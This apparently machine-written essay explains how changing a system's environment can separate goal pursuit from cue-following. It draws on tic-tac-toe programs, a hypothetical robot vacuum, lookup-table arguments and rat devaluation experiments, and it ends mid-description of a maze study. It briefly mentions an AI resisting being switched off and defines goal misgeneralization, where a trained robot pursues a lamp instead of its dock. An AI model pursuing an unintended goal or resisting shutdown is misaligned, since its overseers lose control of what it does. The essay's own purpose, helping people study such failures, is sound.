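# Behavior in New Environments as a Test of Whether a System Has a Goal

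## What it means to ask whether a system has a goal

Psychologists, biologists and computer scientists often want to know whether an animal, a person or a program is pursuing a goal, and one of their main ways of finding out is to change its environment. A system that succeeds in familiar surroundings may be pursuing an outcome, or it may be responding to features of those surroundings that happen to lead to the outcome there. Both explanations predict the same behavior until a well-chosen change makes their predictions differ. When the usual route is blocked, a system pursuing the outcome should find another, whereas a system responding to the features should keep responding to them even though they no longer lead to the outcome.

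In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One takes the board and the rules and works out its move by minimax, a search procedure that follows every possible continuation to the end and scores the final boards, say 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It then carries the scores back move by move, taking the highest available score on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. The other program looks up its move in a table that has one move for every position. If someone fills in the table from the minimax program's moves, no opponent can tell the two players apart.

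If the rule changes so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the searching program works without modification. It takes the rules as an input, so it gives the final boards the opposite scores, and the same search finds good moves for the new game. The table still holds the old moves, and Shah expects the player that uses it to lose to "any opponent with half a brain".

This example illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. A *policy* is the full rule that fixes what a system does in each situation. The table is a policy written out in full, covering at most 19,683 boards, since each of the nine squares is empty, X or O. The ordinary game is the *home environment*, the setting in which evolution, learning or training shaped the behavior (here, the setting for which somebody filled in the table). The reversed game is a *test environment*, a changed setting in which the rival explanations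 predict different behavior. A *cue* is a feature that the system responds to and that goes along with a good outcome in the home environment, such as two of one's own marks in a line with the remaining square empty. A *heuristic* is a rule that acts on a few cues and ignores other information. For example, many children play tic-tac-toe by completing a line if they can, otherwise blocking the opponent's line, and otherwise taking the center. That heuristic is *niche-tuned*, meaning that it works only where its cues stay reliable, and under the reversed rule its first step, completing a line, loses the game immediately. The table uses the whole board rather than a few cues, but it fails for the same reason, because nothing in it depends on what counts as winning. A *goal* is an outcome that the system changes its behavior to bring about when the old means stop working.

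The reversal does not rule out every goal for the table player. Another program could search just as the minimax player does but have the old scoring built in, so that it aims for three in a row whatever the current rule is. If it breaks ties the same way as the table, it will make the same moves as the table in the reversed game too. The reversal is therefore evidence against "it is trying to win" but not against "it is trying to get three in a row." To test the second description, an experimenter would need a different change, perhaps a larger board, where the search would still run but the table would have no entries.

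Shah's general claim is that people attribute goals to a system to predict what it will do in situations they have not yet seen. The new situation that concerned him was a human trying to switch off an AI system.

### Three meanings of "it has a goal"

A commenter on Shah's post suggested that making the table, or at least choosing it from all possible tables, must have required goal-directed behavior. Shah agreed but said this goal need not be inside the program.

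The exchange shows that "the system has a goal" can mean different things. It can mean that an outcome is the best guide to predicting the system's behavior, or that the system contains a representation of the outcome that helps produce the behavior. It can also mean only that natural selection or a designer gave the system its behavior because of the outcome. The minimax player has the goal of winning in all three senses, while the table player has it only in the third, because its maker wanted it to win.

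The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, traces each meaning to a different scientific debate. The predictive meaning is close to the view that Ernest Nagel defended in the 1970s. Nagel looked for two features that an observer could find in the behavior itself. Plasticity is the capacity to reach the end state by different paths and from different starting points, and persistence is the capacity to stay on course through internal adjustments when something disturbs the system. His standard example was the human body keeping the water content of the blood at 90 percent. The representational meaning belongs to research on animal minds, where researchers disagree about whether some animals act from states resembling beliefs and desires. Evolutionary biologists use the meaning that refers to selection when they write that worker honeybees eat one another's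 eggs because they "want" the queen's offspring reared instead. This is shorthand for why the behavior evolved and doesn't require that bees want anything.

Real animals can have a goal in one of these senses and not in another. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, lose sight of it on the way, and appear to scan the terrain before setting out. Experiments traced this behavior to a rule of thumb in which the presence or absence of horizontal lines in the spider's field of vision sets its direction from moment to moment, though an observer would naturally credit the spider with a plan. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water every day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that the goal of this movement is constant light, as an experimenter can show with artificial lamps, and that its function is a constant supply of oxygen, which in nature varies with sunlight. Okasha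 thinks Wright has the biology slightly wrong (the benefit is more likely to be something like avoiding predators) but accepts the distinction. Light is a cue to the benefit, and keeping it constant is the outcome that best predicts where the plankton will go.

A behavior may even have been selected because it benefits an organism other than the animal that performs it. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, which makes a sheep more likely to eat the ant and so complete the fluke's life cycle.

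A behavioral test directly addresses only the predictive meaning, since the experimenter changes the environment and measures whether the outcome still predicts the system's behavior. Concluding that the system represents the outcome requires a further argument that no simpler mechanism could plausibly have produced the same flexibility, and *Portia* shows how easily that argument goes wrong. Okasha considers the link between representation and behavior too indirect for fully explicit behavioral criteria and expects that judgment will always be needed. The test is even less informative about origins, because a behavior that evolved for an outcome can stop producing it when conditions change, even though its evolutionary history is the same.

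Okasha also doubts that the predictive meaning is enough on its own. A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any starting point and returns there after a push, and Nagel had to add a rather obscure further condition to avoid counting it as goal-directed. A salmon may be heading for a home stream that has dried up, so the goal cannot simply be whatever end state the behavior reaches. And people, the clearest case of creatures with goals, often lack persistence because they get distracted, change their minds or give up. Okasha thinks the underlying problem is that a system's actual behavior heavily underdetermines its goal. He concedes that hypothetical behavior might help, though he would rather appeal to internal factors. The concession matters here because a test environment turns some, but not all, of that hypothetical behavior into actual behavior. His point about people also implies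 that a system that stops trying in the test environment may still have had a goal in its original environment.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett built the best-known defense of the predictive meaning. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asked how a person might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. One could take the *physical stance* and trace the machine's electrical states through the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. One could take the *design stance* and follow its program, assuming that every part works as designed, but even in 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict this way. Or one could take the *intentional stance*, which means treating the machine as a rational agent, ascribing to it the information and goals it ought to have in its situation, and predicting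 the move that would best serve those goals. In 1971 Dennett claimed only that ascribing beliefs and desires to such machines yields predictions, not that the machines really have them. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, made the stronger claim that having beliefs is simply being a system whose behavior this strategy reliably predicts. He added that anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter.

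Dennett answers the objection that this criterion is too generous by arguing that it is hard to satisfy across many circumstances. A simple device, such as his example of a thermostat, is connected to its surroundings in only one or two ways, and an engineer can move it to another job without altering it. When a system with rich senses and many ways of acting is placed in a changed environment, it will register the change and move into a new internal state in which it operates effectively there. On this view, predictability over a wide enough range of environments constrains what is inside the system, even though the criterion is only about behavior.

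### Inner and outer environments

Someone who predicts a system's behavior from the intentional stance can ignore its internal mechanism. For the same reason, successful behavior in familiar surroundings reveals very little about that mechanism. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, first published in 1969, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon (1996) distinguished an adapted system's inner environment, its own substance and organization, from its outer environment, the surroundings it operates in. Where the two suit each other, an observer who knows the goal and the surroundings can often predict the behavior with few assumptions about the inner environment. For example, someone who knows that an animal lives in a snowy landscape can predict that it has white fur. Economists work out how a profit-maximizing firm will change its prices after a sales tax without studying how the firm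 makes decisions. In Simon's words, "the behavior takes on the shape of the task environment". Writing elsewhere on rationality in economics, Simon made the stricter claim that once the goals are fixed, rational behavior depends only on the environment.

Very different mechanisms can therefore produce the same performance. Birds and airplanes both fly, and clocks can keep time whether they run on weights or batteries. The two tic-tac-toe players are another example.

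The inner environment shows when conditions exceed what it can handle. Simon observes that a bridge in ordinary service is just a fairly smooth and level surface for vehicles, and that people learn the physical properties of its materials only when they overload it. He says the same of an electric motor that has to reverse faster than it can. The bridge gives a good reason to look outside the usual conditions, but overloading differs in kind from the change in Shah's example. Overloading makes the task harder and reveals whichever part of the structure limits performance. Reversing the rule of tic-tac-toe changes which moves are good without requiring more computing power. A system that collapses under load has suffered a *capability failure*, meaning that it can no longer act effectively toward anything. The observer learns about its limits but hardly anything about what it was pursuing.

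Simon's other famous example is an ant crossing a beach. Its path looks irregular when drawn on paper, and a friend who saw the sketch might take it for the track of a skier on a rocky slope. The ant has a general sense of where home lies and deals with each obstacle as it comes. The path's complexity comes mostly from the beach, and another small creature with the same home might leave much the same track. Simon treats this as a hypothesis to check against the ant's behavior in the same or similar environments. He notes that the ant has a revealing weakness, since a person can easily trap it in a deep detour. *Models of Environment* (2016), a later commentary on his work, gives a reason to use several environments rather than one. The inner architecture stays the same across environments, so it is relevant to explaining behavior in all of them.

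Behavior in a system's usual environment can still be informative if the observer records the process as well as the result. Simon discusses a puzzle in which each letter of DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT stands for a digit. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten digits to the ten letters. Assigning digits one letter at a time and abandoning each line of search at its first contradiction reduces the search to a tree of 68 branches, and starting with the most constrained columns removes nearly all of the trial and error. Every method gives the same answer, but Simon thought an observer might well infer which one the solver had used, and might detect memory limits from the solver's mistakes. Similarly, the minimax player would presumably take longer to choose its moves than the table player.

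### Why a utility function can describe anything

It might seem simpler to ask whether the system maximizes a utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes or whole histories that ranks them by how much the system favors them. This settles nothing, because without restrictions such a function exists for any behavior whatever. Write *h* for everything that has happened so far and *a* for the next action, and define

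$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The policy now earns the maximum at every step, by construction. The table player maximizes a function of this kind before the rule changes and keeps maximizing it afterwards, even though it is then losing. A player that always takes the leftmost empty square also maximizes a function of this kind.

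Shah made this argument in a follow-up to the tic-tac-toe post. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez extended it to every object in the universe, since each perfectly maximizes a function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behavior and 0 to any others. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) uses the example of a creature that only twitches on the ground, and notes that the observation is older than Shah's post. Dennett had illustrated the same difficulty with the lectern he was speaking from. Suppose the lectern believes that it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. We would then correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett rejects this description because it adds no predictive power, since everyone already knew what the lectern would do and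 chose the beliefs and desires to match.

The observer writes the descriptions of the lectern and the twitching creature after seeing their behavior, and could have written equally good ones for the opposite behavior, so no test environment can count against them. By contrast, "It is trying to win" assigns numbers only to final results, and anyone can state it before the rule changes, so the table player's defeat is evidence against it. Formal results show how far such restrictions on rewards, together with choices in several environments, narrow down the reward functions that fit an agent.

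It is less clear exactly what should count as a goal. Fernandez accepts that the argument is sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherent choice and goals. Shah wanted to count "human well-being" as a goal, but not "the particular policy" or a rule such as picking actions that start with the letter A, and he admitted that he had no theoretical way to separate them. Requiring a goal to be shorter than the list of actions it explains would exclude the particular policy. It would not exclude the letter-A rule, which is very short, but that rule fails as a goal because it concerns the names of actions rather than their effects.

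## How a changed environment separates a goal from a heuristic

A hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner drives back to its charging dock whenever its battery runs low. Its makers trained it in a room where a bright lamp hangs over the dock. An engineer wants to know whether the robot has the goal of reaching the dock or is following the heuristic "drive toward the brightest light." Both explanations predict the same trip in the training room.

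### The steps of the test

The engineer first names the candidate outcome (contact with the dock) and the rival cue (the lamp). If she skips this step, she can claim that wherever the robot stops was its goal, and no result will count against that claim. She needs to name the cue to know which feature of the room to change.

She then separates the dock from the lamp by moving the dock to a second corner of the room and the lamp to a third, leaving the original corner empty. A robot that pursues the dock should end up at the dock, a light-follower should end up under the lamp, and a robot that repeats its old route should end up in the empty corner. If she moved the lamp and the dock together to a new corner, reaching the dock would rule out route-repeating but not light-following. If she instead placed the lamp in one of the four corners at random, a light-follower would reach the dock in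 a quarter of the runs, and those runs would give no information about goals. Removing the lamp is a weaker test than moving it, because a light-follower would have nothing to follow and its wandering would look like any other breakdown.

The changed room must preserve the abilities that the task needs. The wheels may stall on a thick carpet, and the engineer would then learn about the robot's motors rather than its goal, as with Simon's overloaded bridge. She can check for this by putting the lamp back over the dock in the carpeted room. If the robot gets there, its wheels and steering work on carpet. She also needs to check that its camera can pick out the dock without the lamp's light, an ability that only a robot pursuing the goal would need.

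The test also works only if the robot can detect the change. Suppose the dock has been moved behind a cardboard box, and the robot navigates by a stored map. It will drive to the dock's old corner whether it is pursuing the dock or repeating its route. Okasha's salmon, heading for a stream that has dried up, is in the same situation.

Finally, the engineer has to observe the robot before it can relearn. After a few dozen charges in the new corner, a robot that only follows cues may have picked up a new one, such as the color of the wall behind the dock, and its later runs will look like flexible pursuit of a goal. Experimenters who work with animals often withhold the reward during the test for this reason. But the engineer can't prevent all learning, because the robot still has to learn that the dock has moved. She can let it roam the rearranged room with a full battery and the dock's current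 off, so that its camera can register where the dock is but no charge rewards any particular route.

### Four results

The robot's behavior in the rearranged room can fall into four broad patterns.

| Result | What the robot does | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same outcome by new means | Takes a new route to the dock | Pursuit of the named outcome | Another cue may still lead to the dock |
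| Old response, outcome lost | Heads for the light and stays there without charging | The cue-following heuristic | The robot may not have detected that the dock moved |
| Effective pursuit of a different outcome | Finds its way around obstacles to some other place | A goal, but not the named one | Several outcomes may fit the same behavior |
| General collapse | Stalls or drives in circles | A capability failure | What the robot was pursuing, if anything |

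A robot that only steers toward light and a robot whose goal is to be under the lamp will both finish under the lamp. An engineer can tell them apart by putting a low barrier between the robot and the lamp. A robot that only steers toward light will keep pushing against the barrier. If the robot instead backs away from the light, goes around the barrier and then approaches the light again, it is changing its behavior to get under the lamp. If the robot was trained to reach a dock but pursues the lamp in this way instead, AI researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

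### How much one result counts

Suppose a goal-pursuer succeeds in the test environment with probability 0.9 if its abilities survive the change and 0.1 if they do not, while a cue-follower succeeds with probability 0.1 either way. Write *s* for the probability that the abilities survive. The goal-pursuer's overall chance of success is then

$$P(\text{success}\mid\text{goal}) = 0.9s + 0.1(1-s) = 0.1 + 0.8s.$$

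A result favors whichever explanation made it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. A success therefore counts for the goal by

$$\frac{0.1+0.8s}{0.1} = 1+8s \ \text{ to } 1,$$

and a failure counts against it by

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9-0.8s} \ \text{ to } 1.$$

| Probability that abilities survive | A success counts for the goal | A failure counts against the goal |
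|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 8.2 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

If the system's abilities are certain to survive the change in environment, success and failure are equally strong evidence. A small doubt about their survival barely weakens the evidence from a success but almost halves the evidence from a failure, because a broken ability readily explains why a goal-pursuer failed but not why a cue-follower succeeded. If the abilities have a 50 percent chance of surviving and the engineer initially puts the probability of a goal at 50 percent, a success raises that probability to about 83 percent, while a failure lowers it only to about 36 percent.

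Repeating the test in the same room does not repair this. If the carpet disables the robot once, it presumably disables it every time. With survival still a coin toss, *n* failures in a row in one room count against the goal by

$$\frac{0.9^n}{0.5\times 0.9^n + 0.5\times 0.1^n} \ \text{ to } 1,$$

which starts at 1.8 and never exceeds 2, however many runs the engineer adds. Four failures in four different rooms count about 10.5 to 1 if the robot's abilities survive or fail independently in each. A separate check that the wheels work on the carpet would do more than either, because it raises *s* directly.

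### How a system with a goal can fail

A system whose motors and senses work well can still miss the goal it is pursuing. *Goal-directedness*, an essay on comparing goal explanations with other explanations, uses the example of a wasp that flies into a sugar-water trap. By the essay's initial criteria for a good explanation, "it wants to be in the trap" does better than "it wants sugar," because the wasp ends up in the trap. By the same criteria, a weak chess player who usually loses to a stronger one might seem to be trying to lose. The essay's remedy is to attribute a goal together with limits on the system's reasoning, knowledge and beliefs, then ask what a system with that goal and those limits would do.

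A false belief can make a competent system miss an outcome it could have reached. The essay imagines a chess program called Shallow Green that stores a small collection of winning endgames. The program tracks its two knights separately, although they are interchangeable under the rules. If it arrives at a stored position with the "wrong" knight on the board, it may not recognize the position and may go on to lose. Someone who saw only the loss might conclude that winning was not its goal.

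A missing sense can have the same effect. Suppose an animal cannot tell poisonous berries from sweet ones, and that a poisonous berry lowers its well-being by 100 units while a sweet one raises it by 2. If a fraction *p* of the berries are poisonous, eating one at random changes its well-being by 2(1 − *p*) − 100*p* on average, which is negative when *p* exceeds 1/51. Above that fraction, the animal does best to leave all the berries alone. An observer who can tell the berries apart will see it walk past sweet ones and may wrongly infer that it isn't looking for food.

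The drawbacks of adjusting may also outweigh the value of the outcome. A squirrel that can reach a feeder only by crossing open ground under a hawk may well stay in its tree. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which is about intelligence rather than goals, the philosopher Ned Block distinguished dispositions from capacities. A disposition is what a system does given an input, while a capacity is what it would do given that input and suitable internal states, such as the right motivation. The squirrel has the capacity to reach the feeder but, while the hawk is there, not the disposition. An experimenter can find this out by removing the hawk and watching whether the squirrel goes to the feeder.

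If allowances of this kind don't count as added complexity, they can be used to explain any behavior, as with Dennett's lectern. *Goal-directedness* proposes treating an explanation as more complex the more the system's supposed model of the world differs from the observer's. In an experiment, it is better to test the allowance separately. If the animal really avoids sweet berries because it can't recognize them, it should start eating them once the experimenter gives them a mark that the animal can see and has had a chance to learn.

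### How a heuristic can pass

The cue may still work in the test environment. The engineer moved the lamp, but the dock may also hum, and the robot may be steering by the sound. Suppose there is a probability *q* that some cue she has overlooked still leads to the dock, and that a cue-follower then succeeds as often as an able goal-pursuer, with probability 0.9. The cue-follower's overall chance of success is then 0.1 + 0.8*q*. If the goal-pursuer's abilities are certain to survive the change and *q* is 0.25, a success counts only 3 to 1 for the goal instead of 9 to 1, while a failure still counts 7 to 1 against it. An overlooked cue thus weakens the evidence from successes much as a lost ability weakens the evidence from failures. Repetition doesn't help here either. If the hum leads the robot to the dock in one trial, it can do so in every trial, so any number of successes in that room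 counts for less than 4 to 1, and the engineer learns more by silencing the dock.

A system can also relearn so quickly that it does so during the first run. A robot that starts toward the lamp, gets no contact and then tries one corner after another may reach the dock within a minute. An engineer who records only where it finishes will count the run as evidence of a goal. Its first movements are more informative, since a robot that has registered the dock's new position should set off toward it. Even so, trying other corners after the lamp has failed is some evidence of a goal, because a pure light-follower would have stayed at the lamp.

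A setting that is new to the experimenter may be familiar to the system. If the makers trained the robot in thousands of simulated rooms, including some where the lamp and the dock stood apart, the rearranged room is part of its home environment. The robot may have learned a special rule for that arrangement, so its success would show only that the training worked. The engineer can check the training records for such rooms. Wild animals and adult humans usually have no such records, so the experimenter has to guess what they have encountered before.

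### A table large enough to pass every test

The worry about prior coverage applies to any set of tests, because a system might have had a stored response ready for each test it passed. Block gave the classic version of this objection as an argument about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. If the test lasts an hour, only finitely many conversations can be typed in that time, so a very large team could in principle list all those in which one party replies sensibly throughout. A simple machine could then find a listed conversation that begins with the judge's opening sentence and print the next line. When the judge replies, the machine would find a conversation that begins with all three sentences, and so on. In Block's view, this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would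 have a sensible answer to anything the judge might type.

Block extended the argument from conversation to behavior in general. If a robot's senses can distinguish only finitely many patterns, there are finitely many sequences of patterns in a given time, and programmers could in principle list a response to each in a table. The same argument applies to goals, because a big enough table could send a robot to its dock from anywhere in any room, even if nothing inside it computes a route or represents the dock as an outcome to reach.

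The usual reply is that nobody could build such a table, because each feature of the situation that can vary independently multiplies the number of entries. Covering the reversed rule as well doubles the tic-tac-toe table's 19,683 entries. Covering every combination of ten independent yes-or-no rule changes takes 1,024 times as many entries as the original table, or about 20 million, while the minimax program hardly grows.

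In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque compares two methods that a person who cannot add could use to sum lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. The person sits in a room and follows a book. One book has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty, and the person finds each answer by looking up the numbers in turn. This book needs 10<sup>200</sup> entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. The other is a pamphlet with a ten-by-ten grid of the sums of single digits. It explains how to use the grid to add one digit to a three-digit number, how to repeat this down a column of twenty digits, and how to work through the ten columns from right to left, carrying what is left over. The pamphlet works for every list. Levesque argues that a person who memorizes it has learned to add, whether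 or not they know they are adding.

A partial table has the same problem. A table with 10<sup>20</sup> entries, already at the limit of what Levesque thought anyone could build, has a 1 in 10<sup>180</sup> chance of containing a randomly chosen list. A tester who picks lists at random will almost certainly pick a missing one on the first try.

Block anticipated the objection about size. He estimated that his machine would need some 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, but replied that his argument required only that the machine be logically possible. That reply is fair for his purpose, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and one conceivable counterexample refutes a definition. An experimenter testing a real robot, however, wants to know which physically possible mechanism is inside it, so she can rule out a table too large to exist.

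The computer scientist Stuart Shieber turned this reply into a statistical argument. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is conceivable but asks how likely a system without the general ability is to pass a long series of randomly chosen tests. Suppose a system responds correctly to no more than half of all possible inputs. The probability that it gets more than three-quarters of *k* random inputs right is then less than

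$$e^{-k/16}.$$

For 100 inputs this is about 1 in 500, and for 300 it is about 1 in 140 million. A good score on a random sample therefore shows, with a small and known risk of error, that the system can handle a large share of the range. If the range is too big for any table to cover, the system must be doing something other than looking up answers.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a conversation can last before a table of stored answers runs out of room. He assumes that speech carries about 17 bits of information per second, so each extra second multiplies the required storage by roughly 100,000. He then allows the machine one bit in every Planck volume, a cube whose sides are about 10<sup>−35</sup> meters long, which he calls a gross overestimate of what matter can hold. The answers also have to travel from storage to the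 judge, which takes longer in a bigger memory. Under these limits, the longest conversation a memorizing machine could sustain is about 27 seconds. With a terabit in every cubic centimeter and a memory one mile in radius, the limit falls to less than 6 seconds.

These calculations rule out a pure lookup table in any test that draws environments widely and at random. Experiments on goals rarely choose environments that way. An experimenter usually has a handful that were easy to set up, and a modest stock of responses could cover them all. Block suggested that a machine that only had to do as well as an ordinary, distractible person might combine a small table with a bag of tricks. He had in mind the program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It picked out key words such as "father" and turned the user's sentences into questions. It fooled people in short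 conversations, but rarely anyone who set out to explore its limits.

A bundle of heuristics is a more realistic alternative to a goal than a table is, because it can be small. If six features of a room can each take ten values, a table covering every combination needs a million entries, but a bundle with one correction for each value needs only sixty, provided that the right response to one feature doesn't depend on the others. An experimenter who changes one feature at a time will never be able to tell such a bundle from a goal. She needs to test combinations in which the separate corrections together produce the wrong action, such as a moved dock that calls for a left turn and a new cabinet that makes the left turn a dead end.

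Combinations of changes are harder for every system, so they also raise the risk of a capability failure, but they can provide stronger evidence of a goal. If the bundle of heuristics copes with single changes as well as a goal-pursuer does, success after a single change doesn't favor either explanation. If a combination lowers the bundle's chance of success to 0.1 and the goal-pursuer has an even chance of remaining capable enough to succeed, success favors the goal by 5 to 1.

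*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* distinguishes goal-directed behavior from a goal-directed internal mechanism. It leaves open whether "heuristic grab-bags" could reliably achieve complicated goals in diverse environments. Its example is a maze-solver that may be using good heuristics or may be running depth-first search, which follows one path until it ends and then backs up to try the next. A commenter objected that these two solvers would behave alike only in the mazes used for training and testing, not in every maze. If the commenter is right, the solvers behave differently in some maze, but the experimenter still has to find it.

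A bundle of heuristics or a lookup table that covered every case would have the goal in the predictive sense, so its success would no longer be a false positive. It would be a counterexample only to the inference from behavior to an internal representation, and even that is disputable. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that a computer could produce an exhaustive table automatically, by transforming an intelligent program into a faster equivalent with a fixed lifespan. He argues that anyone who attributes mental states to the original program should also attribute them to the table. Someone who thinks a goal requires a particular kind of mechanism will have to look inside the system, because by hypothesis it would succeed in every environment.

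## Laboratory tests on animals and people

A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it wants food and expects pressing to produce it, or because the sight of the lever now triggers pressing, whatever the result. Psychologists call the first a goal-directed action and the second a habit. Two experimental changes define the distinction. In outcome devaluation, the experimenter makes the reward unwanted after training and then sees whether the animal still works for it. In contingency degradation, the reward stays attractive but now comes whether or not the animal acts. A goal-directed action should decline after either change, while a habit should persist, at least for a while.

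In these tests, a rat that pursues food reveals its goal by pressing less, whereas the robot revealed its goal by succeeding in a new way after its dock was moved. Animals press less for many other reasons, including feeling ill, so most of the work in designing these experiments goes into ruling those out.

### Making the reward unwanted

The classic demonstration comes from Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food, either sugar or grain pellets, and gave them the other type regardless of what they did. The experimenters then took the lever away and made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, until they refused it. This was the food earned by pressing for the experimental group and the other food for the control group. When the lever came back, the experimental group pressed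 less than the control group. The result held in both experiments, one of which gave the two foods on separate days and the other in strict alternation within each session.

The control group rules out general sickness or a dislike of the box as the reason one group pressed less. Both groups had been ill and had lost their appetite for a food they used to eat in that box. They differed only in whether pressing had produced that food. Later tests, in which pressing delivered food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

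The lever delivered nothing during the main test, so a rat pressing purely out of habit could not learn to press less by getting a nauseating pellet after each press. A rat that presses less then must be combining two things it learned at different times, that pressing yields this pellet and that this pellet is now repulsive. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, one group of rats ignored the devaluation as long as the lever delivered nothing, but pressed clearly less once it delivered the nauseating food again. An experimenter who had tested them only with the food being delivered would have mistaken their habit for a goal-directed action.

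Adams reported in 1982 that the effect of devaluation depends on the amount of training. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after devaluation. Rats that had made 500 would no longer eat the devalued food, but they still pressed about as often as rats whose food had not been devalued.

The schedule of rewards also affects whether devaluation reduces pressing. On a ratio schedule, every press has the same chance of producing food. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after some time has passed and stays available until the next press, much as a flower refills with nectar. According to *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019), the devaluation experiments before Adams and Dickinson's all used interval schedules and found no effect. In 1983, Dickinson and colleagues compared the two schedules directly. Devaluation reduced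 pressing only in the ratio-trained rats, whether the researchers matched them to the interval-trained rats on the chance of food per press or on the amount of food per minute.

What remains different between the schedules is how much an extra press achieves. If *B* is the number of presses per minute and *Y* the number of pellets per minute, then

$$Y_{\text{ratio}} = nB \qquad\text{and}\qquad Y_{\text{interval}} = \frac{B}{tB + a},$$

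where *n* is the chance of food per press, *t* is the average wait before food becomes available, and *a* depends on the pattern of pressing. Suppose *n* is 1/20, *t* is one minute and *a* is 1. A rat that doubles its rate from 10 to 20 presses a minute then doubles its income on the ratio schedule, from 0.5 to 1 pellet a minute. On the interval schedule its income rises only from 0.91 to 0.95.

Dickinson proposed in 1985 that this also explains the effect of long training. A heavily trained rat presses at a high, steady rate, so it no longer experiences how the food supply changes when it presses more or less, and its pressing stops depending on the outcome. On this account, the number of presses has no effect of its own. A 2010 experiment by Kosaki and Dickinson is consistent with this idea. Rats that had a choice between two levers, each producing a different food on an interval schedule,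 remained sensitive to devaluation even when only one lever was present at the test, while rats with matched training on a single lever did not. A rat that alternates between levers regularly stops pressing each one and finds that that lever's food stops coming, so it would continue to experience the connection between pressing and food.

Some results do not fit this account, though. In *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior*, three groups ignored devaluation after extended training, including one on a ratio schedule. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats working for sugar solution became insensitive to devaluation but rats working for grain pellets did not, even though both groups had pressed at similar rates during training. Each group had only five rats, but the comparison suggests that a result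 obtained with one reward may not hold for another.

### Making the action pointless

Devaluation tests whether behavior depends on the outcome's value, but it does not directly test whether the animal registers that its action no longer affects the outcome. Hammond tested this in 1980 by dividing a session into seconds. The first press in any second had a fixed chance of producing food, and he varied the chance that food would arrive at the end of a second without a press. When the two chances were equal, pressing no longer made food more likely, and rats that had previously pressed for food largely stopped.

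They may simply have been busy eating, since the free deliveries greatly increased the amount of food. Balleine and Dickinson dealt with this in 1998 by changing the type of free food. Their rats pressed a lever that paid off one time in twenty, and the experimenters then added free food with a probability of 0.05 in every second without a press. If the free food was the same as the earned food, the gain from pressing was

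$$P(\text{food}\mid\text{press}) - P(\text{food}\mid\text{no press}) = 0.05 - 0.05 = 0.$$

If the free food was different from the lever's food, the rats had just as much to eat, but they could still get the lever's food only by pressing. These rats pressed more than rats that got the same food from both sources.

Contingency degradation requires giving free food during the test, so it cannot rule out relearning as a devaluation test without food can. Comparing same and different foods reduces this problem, because a rat that had learned only how much reward followed pressing and waiting, not which food, would have no reason to treat the two conditions differently. Rats may still tire faster of a food that comes from two sources, so a difference between the conditions could reflect the food's lower value rather than what the rats think the lever does.

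### A place or a turn

Decades before the lever experiments, Edward Tolman and his students at Berkeley used mazes to study what a rat has learned when it reliably runs to food. The rat might have learned where the food is or learned to turn right. If it always starts from the same place, both lead it to the same arm.

In 1946, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish compared learning a place with learning a turn, using a cross-shaped maze that rats entered sometimes from one end and sometimes from the opposite end. Eight rats always found food in the same place, which required a right turn from one entrance and a left turn from the other. For eight others, the food was always to the right, so its place changed with the entrance. All the rats with a fixed place learned within eight trials and then made ten runs without an error. None of the rats with a fixed turn learned that quickly, and five had still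 not learned after 72 trials.

This shows that places were easier to learn than turns in that room. In 1957 Frank Restle reviewed the experiments that followed and concluded that neither kind of learning is easier in general. Rats tend to learn places when they can see plenty of landmarks outside the maze, and rely more on turns when they can't. In another maze experiment, published in 1946, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish blocked the path the rats had learned and offered eighteen new ones fanning out from a round table. About 36 percent of the rats chose the path that led close to where the food had been, compared with roughly 6 percent expected by chance. This result is harder to interpret because a lamp had been shining near the food, and critics later pointed out that the rats could have headed for the light, like the robot vacuum cleaner.

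Packard and McGaugh (1996) used a cross maze to find out whether what a rat has learned changes with practice. In training, the rats started from the south arm and found food in the west arm. On days 8 and 16, the experimenters started them from the north arm instead. A rat that had learned the place would still go west, while a rat that had learned to turn left would go east. Just before these tests, the experimenters injected some rats with lidocaine, a local anesthetic that temporarily silences a small region of the brain. They injected it into either the hippocampus, which is important for spatial memory, or the caudate nucleus, which is important for learned responses. Other rats received salt water.

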